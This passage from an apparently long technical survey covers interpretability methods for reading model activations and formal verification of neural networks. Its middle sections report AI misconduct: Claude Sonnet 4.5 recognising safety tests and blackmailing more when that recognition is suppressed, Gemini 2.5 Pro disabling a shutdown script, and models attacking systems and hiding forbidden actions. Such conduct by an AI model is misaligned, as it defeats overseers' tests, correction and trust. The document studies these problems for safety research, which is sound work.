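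Averaging over contexts separates a general tendency to say a word from the word's use in one prompt, but it can also hide an effect. Suppose an activation raises the score of "Paris" by 1 when the model answers questions about capitals, and lowers it by 1 in a game where naming the city loses. If the two contexts are equally common, the average effect is zero, so "Paris" will not appear in the readout even though the activation affects the answer in both. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

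A reader who can search every layer and position will usually find some suggestive word. One protection is to decide in advance where to look and which words to count. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether the lens can predict the behaviour of a model built to have unspoken evaluation awareness. It uses fixed groups of words and the layers between 38% and 92% of the model's depth, a range taken from Gurnee and colleagues' work.

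### Models that describe activations

A list of words can be hard to interpret, so some researchers train a language model to describe activations in sentences. In LatentQA, a model receives activations and a question in ordinary English, such as what instructions the model that produced them was following. During training, researchers know the right answers because they chose the text that produced the activations. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations (listed under December 2025 in *Transformer Circuits Thread*, RSS Parrot's feed of Anthropic's interpretability work).

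When one model describes another's activations, researchers can check its answers mostly on matters that are visible in the text. They have few right answers for the questions they most want to ask, such as whether a model intends to deceive. The describing model can also produce a likely answer from its general knowledge. If the activations reveal that the conversation is about a failing company, it might say "the assistant is worried about being shut down" only because such a story would probably continue that way.

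In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe activations without needing right answers to learn from. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy tries to recover the activation from the description alone. They train the pair with reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate reconstruction. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested, and agents with access to the descriptions outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

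But the reward does not require a description to be true. The two copies could use "the user is anxious" as a signal for some pattern of activations that has nothing to do with anxiety, and reconstruction would be just as good as long as the second copy had learned the signal too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, and they confirmed their main cases with other methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model may invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. These problems are a good reason to treat a description as a hypothesis and test it by steering or by changing the prompt.

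### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can ruin a safety test, because good behaviour then shows only how the model acts when it recognises a test. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, this happened when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests.

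Anthropic compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that representations of "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger. These representations were also active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

The researchers then tried to suppress this recognition. They took the difference in activations between a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted this vector while the model ran (Nanda 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that, across honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) and longer conversations with an auditor, the model mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved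 more. Nanda, Engels and colleagues put the rate of misaligned behaviour with steering at roughly 8%. They also report that the vector from a single pair of prompts was the best method, and that SAEs did not beat it.

The strength of the 8% result as evidence depends on what else the vector changed. A prompt about a test may also make a model more cautious. If so, subtracting the vector would reduce that caution, and the model might misbehave more even if it still recognised the test. Steering with random vectors of the same size would test whether any disturbance of that strength has the same effect, but it would not rule out lost caution as the cause. Researchers would need to compare the result with the effect of a vector that lowers caution without changing recognition.

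Some steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail. The model may still have recognised the tests without mentioning them, or the vectors that did raise blackmail may have changed something else too. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call this kind of side effect a core difficulty. They also warn against choosing a vector because it produces more misbehaviour, since the search would then inflate the result. The 8% is therefore good evidence that the original 0% was unreliable, but a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

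Other methods have since given similar results. In some of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the Jacobian lens showed words like "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding representations could make the model behave maliciously. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without mentioning it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

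### Emotion concepts in the same model

Language models sometimes appear happy, apologetic or frustrated. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found internal representations of emotion concepts and showed that these causally influence the model's outputs. Anthropic's 2026 summary for general readers, which has the same title, suggests that such representations may arise naturally because developers train models to act like a character with human-like traits.

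The causal result is needed because a model could learn to represent emotions just from predicting text that contains emotion words. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary from a Stanford neuroscience group, describes emotions as a compact vocabulary for situations, feelings and behaviour. Predicting the next line of a novel requires tracking which character is afraid. A probe for fear might therefore respond to the word "afraid", to a frightened user or to the state of the assistant's own character, with the same output in each case. Steering can show whether the representation affects what the assistant does. In the Claude Haiku 4.5 example, only one of several items related to desperation led to blackmail.

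A representation's causal role in behavior does not show that the model feels anything. A representation of desperation could make blackmail more likely because desperate people in the training texts did drastic things. Knowing about that mechanism would be useful to someone trying to prevent blackmail, whether or not the model feels anything.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it takes much less effort than any method that uses activations, and it sometimes works well. Nanda, Engels and colleagues placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a computer environment where it solved maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or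 allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

Written reasoning can also omit what influenced an answer, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates. The newest models' written reasoning may reveal even less. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

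The Claude result measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but a model with that ability might still write down everything that matters when it plans something harmful. OpenAI's result concerns monitoring directly, but it compares only two models from one company. Given both results, it is risky to rely on the chain of thought alone, though they do not show that it has stopped being useful.

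### Whether to aim for complete understanding

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up the goal of reverse engineering whole networks. It now chooses problems that bear directly on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. One such task is suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. The team starts with the simplest methods and develops new ones only when those fail.

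The team believes that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, so research with frequent feedback moves faster. It also assumes that partial understanding is enough to be useful, as it was with Sonnet 4.5. The team sees no sign that the reconstruction error of dictionary methods will disappear. Backup components make causal tests hard to interpret, and models now use long chains of reasoning and tool use, which circuit methods handle poorly. The team argues that an additional researcher is likely to achieve more with proxy tasks, not that ambitious work is useless.

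One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that this way of choosing projects steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for a research policy, because the curious people whose work led nowhere are mostly forgotten.

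The pragmatic case would weaken more if success on proxy tasks did not carry over to later models. If the steering recipe from Sonnet 4.5 stopped newer models from mentioning tests but no longer changed how they acted, researchers might have learned little from years of such successes about the systems they care about. The case would also weaken if reverse engineering produced a method that outperformed simple ones on the same tasks. The team has said it would welcome this.

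*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. It compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which yields little information per experiment and can give a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows all at once which assumptions were wrong. Mechanistic understanding could similarly distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. The essay also argues that AGI is likely to be very different from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will fail.

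The essay argues that this research does get feedback. Researchers can score descriptions of features by simulation, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons. Circuit researchers can use causal scrubbing, a strict kind of patching that replaces everything an explanation treats as irrelevant. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests the author knows, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. The zero scores leave plenty of room to measure progress, but they also show how far the field is from its goal.

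The progress so far comes from weight-sparse models. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the sentence about Mary and John has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and does not explain the MLPs. In sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. But the essay acknowledges that neurons picked at random from these models are much less clear than those in the published circuits. The next goal it describes is an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers might then learn from that model how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

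A commenter on the essay doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle. To be certain of one answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that could invalidate it, and a large model has too much detail for that. If the goal is a more reliable but still uncertain answer, the commenter sees little reason to call that goal ambitious.

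Another commenter defends the essay by pointing to a limit of simpler methods. Suppose developers train a model until a deception probe stops responding. The training may have removed the deception or moved it to activations that the probe does not read. An account of the mechanism might show which happened.

If the ambitious programme is right, understanding will accumulate. That prediction would look wrong if an interpretable GPT-1 didn't help researchers understand GPT-2, or if scores on the stricter tests stayed near zero after years of work. If simple methods kept working on very different new models, that would also weaken the essay's claim that safety needs deeper knowledge.

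Anthropic's interpretability team moved closer to DeepMind's position a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term agenda to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies how models think at other levels of detail. One reason he gives is that written reasoning reveals less than it used to, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have already misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to each incident, and some of the evidence may exist only in the activations.

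This reasoning weakens the case for DeepMind's advice to begin with the simplest method, which in the Gemini case was reading the chain of thought. That method will work less often if models write less down. But Lindsey's conclusion also depends on activation-based monitors catching what text-based ones miss, at a tolerable rate of false alarms. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious problem, a monitor that catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Researchers can test whether activation-based monitors catch more by running both kinds on incidents whose causes they already know. If the text-based monitors caught the same incidents just as early, there would be much less reason to hurry.

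## How a property of a network is proved

Researchers measure the error rates of probes, circuits and monitors on inputs that they chose. Formal verification also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

### The verification problem

Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a property P, a verifier tries to prove that

f(x) satisfies P for every x in X,

or to find a counterexample, which is an input in X for which P fails.

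Testing can find counterexamples but can also miss them. Suppose someone adds three ReLU neurons to the network r that produce a spike of height 1 and width one ten-millionth, somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The output of r then exceeds 0.5, but a million random tests between −1 and 1 have a 95% chance of missing the spike.

People might want to prove, to use Bollig's examples, that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender, or that a small network always gives the same classification as the large one it replaces. For robustness, *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes X to be the set of inputs whose coordinates all lie within ε of those of a given example. The property is that the margin, which is the right label's score minus a rival label's score, stays above zero.

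A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes answers "unknown" even when the property is true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

### Three bounds on one network

An example is the property from the first section, that r(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5 for every x between −1 and 1.

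*Interval arithmetic* tracks only the lowest and highest values of each quantity. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The other neuron's input, x − 0.5, lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its activation lies between 0 and 0.5. The output is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is sound but loose, because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that both neurons receive the same x. ReLU(x) reaches 1 only when x is 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 only when x is at most 0.5, so the output never reaches 1.

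*Linear relaxation* keeps that fact by bounding each neuron with a straight line in x. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the line that joins its values at the two ends. ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least half its input, because ReLU(z) ≥ z/2 for every z. Together these give

r(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

The two x terms cancel, which cannot happen when only the ranges are known. The relaxation is still imprecise because its straight lines don't follow the bend in each ReLU. At x = 0.5, the upper line allows ReLU(x) to be 0.75, although its real value is 0.5.

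*Splitting* restores the bend by treating the inputs on either side of 0.5 separately, like the case-by-case proof in the first section. Up to 0.5, the second neuron is off and the first is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, both are on and the x terms cancel, leaving an output of 0.5. The bound is now 0.5, the true maximum. Splitting would not have been enough with interval arithmetic alone, because between 0.5 and 1 it still allows one neuron to be at 1 while the other is at 0, which gives a bound of 1.

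| Method | Upper bound on r | Proves r ≤ 0.8? | Proves r ≤ 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | No | No |
| Linear relaxation | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds with one split | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

### Propagating bounds through many layers

CROWN and DeepPoly are two methods that extend linear relaxation to whole networks. Both need a range for every neuron's input. If the range of z is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron is always on or always off, and it is already linear. If z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the neuron is unstable, and the methods use the lines

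αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

CROWN starts from the output and works backwards. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. To find a lower bound, CROWN replaces each unstable neuron with its lower line if the neuron's weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. That leaves a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, so CROWN can repeat the step until only a linear function of the input remains, a·x + c. If X is a box of inputs within ε of x₀, the minimum of this function is

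a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

If the function is a lower bound on the margin between the right label and another label, and this minimum is above zero, the right label scores higher than the other everywhere in the box. Graphics processors can do these calculations quickly.

Every value of α gives a sound bound, so a program can search for the best one. For r, the upper bound is 0.5 + α/2 + |0.5 − α|. This is 1 when α is 0, 1.5 when α is 1, and lowest, at 0.75, when α is 0.5. DeepPoly sets α to 0 if the neuron's range is mostly negative and to 1 if it is mostly positive. For r it sets α to 0, so the bound is no better than the one from interval arithmetic. A later version of CROWN, known as α-CROWN, tunes α by gradient steps and would find the bound of 0.75.

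Errors accumulate in a deep network because the range of each neuron comes from bounds on earlier layers. A loose bound early on widens the ranges of later neurons, which makes more of them unstable and moves their lines further from the true function.

### Branch and bound

When the bound over the whole of X is too loose, a verifier can split X as in the example. It picks an unstable neuron, divides X into the part where the neuron is on and the part where it is off, and bounds each part separately. It sets aside the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest. Once a part has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear there and the verifier can find the exact answer, which makes branch and bound complete. If the verifier has to stop early, the worst bound over all the parts is still sound.

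The choice of neuron affects how long this takes. For r, the program could have split at x = 0 instead. The output is 0 for negative x. For positive x, the first neuron equals x, so a lower line with α = 1 for the other neuron gives a bound of x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. One split is again enough, but only if the program retunes α, because the bound stays at 0.75 if α stays at 0.5. With thousands of unstable neurons, each unhelpful split can double the remaining work, so verifiers estimate in advance which split will tighten the bound most.

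Splitting r only shortened the range of x, but in a deep network, the condition that a hidden neuron is on may cut the box of inputs at an angle. CROWN by itself cannot use such a condition. Suppose the inputs x and y lie between −1 and 1, and a split restricts them to x − y ≥ 0. The largest possible value of y − x is then 0, but a method that uses only the box gives 2. Wang and colleagues solve this by adding an extra term, which in this example means adding β(x − y) to y − x, with β at least 0. This term is never negative where the condition holds, so an upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on y − x. With β = 1 the sum is always 0, which is the exact answer.

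A program can tune β together with α. On a standard set of image-classification problems, this method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear-programming solvers. The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, won the 2021 round of the yearly competition for neural network verifiers.

### Solvers and the ACAS Xu aircraft networks

Researchers can also use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints. They use it to look for a violation of the property, such as an x between −1 and 1 with r(x) > 0.5. If the solver shows that no such x exists, the property holds.

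An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") handles arithmetic combined with "and", "or" and "not". It can treat a neuron with input z and output y as a choice: either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. A mixed-integer solver needs a different encoding, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give in roughly this form:

z = y − s, 0 ≤ y ≤ M(1 − b), 0 ≤ s ≤ Mb

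Here b must be 0 or 1, and M is at least as large as the absolute value of z can get. If b is 0, then s is 0 and y equals z, so the neuron is on. If b is 1, then y is 0 and the neuron is off.

Both encodings leave a solver with up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off for n neurons. Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids checking most of the combinations. It lets a neuron's input and output be inconsistent temporarily, then repairs the mismatch. It considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only after it has adjusted that neuron five times.

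They tested it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, and engineers had trained 45 networks, totalling less than 3 MB, as a possible replacement. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and roughly 13,000 weights. It takes five inputs describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. An earlier certification method had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a fault in situations that were not simulated.

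Katz and colleagues proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of the inputs. The proofs took about eight hours of computing in total. Another property concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. In one network, the solver found an input for which the advice disagreed with the original table. Simulations had shown the same fault, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

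One property failed in 35 of the 36 networks tested. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away. Katz and colleagues later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The fault was in the specification, where a verifier cannot detect it.

The proofs by Katz and colleagues also have a gap, because their solver used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Exact arithmetic would have been far slower. They monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. Researchers still build on the algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, is a framework for convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

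### Why exact verification is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. Assuming P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-complete problem is fast in every case, as with the hard circuit searches described earlier. Katz and colleagues stated that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of their proof and repaired them.

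The problem is in NP because we can check in polynomial time that a violation exists if we are told which neurons are on at an input that violates the property. Fixing which neurons are on makes every ReLU linear, so linear programming can determine whether such an input exists. Katz and colleagues had proposed checking the input itself, but they had not shown that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits.

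To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "a or b or c" as

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

For the clause "a or b or c", the network computes a value that is 0 if all three variables are 0, and 1 otherwise. For "not c", it uses 1 − c in place of c. It then adds up the values of the clauses, so its output is the number of clauses that are true. If a puzzle has 50 clauses, proving that the output never reaches 50 proves that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

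The construction also has to exclude inputs such as 0.4, which represent neither true nor false. The sum ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) does this because, for x between 0 and 1, it equals ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The test that Katz and colleagues had used for this wrongly accepted 0.5.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains hard for networks with only one hidden layer, and for networks whose weights and constants all come from a set of just three numbers. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. One input is enough to show that a property fails, but a proof that it always holds may have to cover exponentially many cases.

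These results concern the worst case. The networks in the proof encode hard puzzles, but a trained network may have few unstable neurons on a small set of inputs. Each ACAS Xu network had 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, but checking the property about distant aircraft took an average of about 37,000 splits per network. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest.

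In the same experiments, the solver took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 to one ACAS Xu input alters the advice, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Researchers can find out how hard a particular network is to verify only by trying.

### Why attention is harder to bound

In an MLP, each activation is multiplied by a fixed weight, so ReLU is the only nonlinear step. In attention, the score for a position is a sum of products of query and key numbers, and changing the text can change both numbers in a product.

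Suppose that q and k both lie between −1 and 1. The graph of their product is a saddle. Two planes give sound upper bounds on it:

qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The plane on the right also gives −1, but the one on the left gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the left plane gives −1 and the right one gives 3. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that the leading earlier method always used the same plane, regardless of which was better. Taking the lower plane at each point gives a tighter bound, but that bound has a crease, so it is no longer linear. Keeping both planes for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially.

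Their solution uses the fact that the smaller of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B). This turns the crease into a ReLU, so a verifier can bound it with the usual lines and tune the slope. They tested it on ten small transformers that classify the sentiment of text. Across 1,400 verification tasks, it was somewhat slower than the earlier method but more precise in most cases.

Splitting also helps less than it does with ReLU, because one split makes a ReLU exactly linear, while a saddle stays curved however small the pieces are. Halving the ranges of both q and k produces four boxes, and the largest error in each is a quarter of the original. There are also many products to handle. An attention head in GPT-2 small adds up 64 of them for each score, or about 323,000 in total for a text of 100 tokens.

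The scores then go through softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Every attention weight therefore depends on every score. If two positions have scores between 0 and 2, each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88. Interval arithmetic would allow both to be 0.88 at once, although the two weights must add up to 1. The head then multiplies each weight by information from its position, which also varies with the text, so there are more products to bound.

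Exponentials also raise a theoretical problem. Bollig shows that, for ReLU networks, an algorithm can decide any property written in a specification language that covers all the examples above. If networks may also use activation functions that contain exponentials, such as sigmoid and tanh, the question of whether such an algorithm exists is equivalent to a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski, which Bollig's 2026 notes list as open. A complete method for these networks might therefore not exist, but it is still possible to compute sound bounds for them.

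### Certified training

The tightness of a bound depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. The network s from the first section gives the same output as r for every input, but interval arithmetic bounds it by 1.5 instead of 1. A third network for the same function is

t(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)).

The inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the outer one lies between 0 and 0.5, and so does t. Interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum without any splits.

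Certified training makes a network easier to verify by favouring weights that give tight bounds on its outputs. At each step, the training program computes these bounds over a small region around each example. It then adjusts the weights to improve the worst result the bounds allow, usually while also reducing the ordinary loss.

The network usually becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs, partly because robustness itself can conflict with accuracy. Suppose that an input of 0.4 belongs to one class and 0.6 to another, and that the network must give a constant answer within 0.15 of each. The two regions overlap between 0.45 and 0.55, so no network can meet this requirement and classify both inputs correctly. It has to misclassify one of them or leave the robustness of one unproved.

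Loose bounds can also make certified training penalise an accurate, robust network as if it were fragile, if it relies on cancellations that the bounds miss, like the one between the neurons of r. Training may then replace a useful computation with a cruder one that is easier to bound.

Certified training can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ordinary networks classify more than 95% of images correctly. By 2024, the best networks with certified training against changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel classified only a little over half of the unaltered images correctly. Certified training also works by shaping the weights, so it cannot make an existing model easier to verify without changing that model.

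## How large a network can be verified, and for which properties

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, began in 2020. A verifier scores on a problem if it proves the property or finds a counterexample within the time limit.

### Results of the 2026 competition

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools and used 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won both times. In the main track of 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, on a rented machine with one graphics processor. These are its results on six of the sets:

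| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
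| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the properties concern robustness. Others are that a controller keeps a small drone stable, or that a network's plan for a power grid breaks the physical limits by no more than a tolerance. Among the older problems, some of the ACAS Xu properties took days to check in 2017 or never finished, but three tools can now settle all 186, taking at most two minutes on each. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no penalised answers. Its two developers had Claude Code write it over two months.

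The 94% makes the tools look more capable than they are, however, because the competitors vote on which sets enter the main track and almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers. Even a deliberately minimal tool without branch and bound settled 46%.

The organisers also don't know most of the right answers, so they accept a claimed proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. The creators of this set had removed nearly all the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have done just as well, though ACT's result may still be a real advance. ACT received ten penalties on other sets and has no result on the set that hides counterexamples to expose false proofs. Ladner and colleagues eventually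 want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Ten million parameters

One rule of thumb from 2025 is that verifiers fail on networks with more than about ten million parameters. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) write only that formal verification "faces scalability and complexity barriers" in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey of malicious structures hidden in networks.

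Ten million parameters is not a hard limit, since α,β-CROWN proved every property set for VGG-16, which is almost 14 times that size. It is also a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, yet the same tool failed on 77 of their 200 cases. Part of this gap comes from the choice of problems, because the transformer set leaves out images that a simple method could already verify. But the kind of network and the size of the input set matter too. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow a change to only one pixel, which probably leaves most neurons stable, whereas attention stays nonlinear even on a small set of inputs.

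Mistral Large 4 has about 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16. The vision transformers are a fairer comparison, and Mistral Large 4 has at least 13 million times as many parameters as those. They also have only two or three layers, and they replace the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify.

### Spreading the work over several processors

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. A verifier has to store the weights, the coefficients of its linear bounds and the slopes α that it tunes. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two techniques for training large models on many graphics processors and tested them on two processors.

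Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficients across processors. On a network with one hidden layer and about 1.07 billion weights, it cut the memory needed on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, however, the tested version uses interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons, which changed the bounds by more than 700 on one six-layer network. The other technique splits only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when it is needed. It produces the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks.

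Vorobyov and Ilyushin used a network with a billion weights only to measure memory, and they report no property proved for it. Their one complete proof concerns an image classifier with about 95 MB of weights, and a single processor completed the same proof with slightly less memory. Splitting the weights across processors saves little memory in branch and bound, because the weights take up little of it. For a small digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB, since the verifier keeps separate slopes for each of thousands of subproblems.

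### Transformers that read text

Liu and colleagues, who used ReLUs to tighten the bounds on attention, tested sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compressed language model with four layers. They searched for the largest ε for which each method could prove that the classification stays the same when the vector for one word moves by up to ε. With six layers, their method proved an ε up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method did. The average time on one dataset rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. The proofs cover changes to only one word, whereas a chatbot's users can change every word.

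Transformers can also write texts of any length, which makes verifying them harder in principle. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, note that verifying transformers is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. They work instead with programs in C-RASP, a small language that can count symbols and compare the counts. One such program recognises correctly nested brackets by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end. An existing tool can then try to prove, for example, that two programs accept exactly the same texts. Learning and verifying each test program took at most five minutes. But the method learns these programs from examples rather than from a transformer's weights, so a proof about a program applies to a transformer only if someone also shows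 that the program and the transformer agree.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose translating the transformer itself into a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a text one token at a time. Each move between states has a weight. The automaton multiplies the weights along each possible path and adds the products to give the text a number, such as its probability. Algorithms for comparing such machines have long existed.

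The translation has two steps. The first uses the fact that attention divides one sum over the earlier tokens by another, so a machine can compute it by keeping running totals. But these totals depend on the last token's query, so a machine reading from the left would need a separate set for every possible last token. The second step builds a table of the model's outputs, with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. A standard matrix approximation then turns the table into an automaton.

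Agarwal and colleagues also give a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is close to that of a known automaton. They measure closeness by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all texts. If that sum is 0.02, the probabilities that the model and the automaton assign to any set of texts differ by at most 0.01. So if the automaton never produces a forbidden text, the model would produce one at most 1% of the time.

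So far this is theory for a one-layer transformer, and Agarwal and colleagues say they have not been able to try it on real transformers. The resources needed grow exponentially with the length of the text. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table would need about 2.5 billion rows just to cover prefixes of up to two tokens.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does without bounds on neurons. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), turn a classifier f into a new classifier g:

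g(x) = the label that f gives most often to x + noise.

The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ in every input value. Suppose that f gives the label "dog" to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above ½. Then g answers "dog" for every input within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

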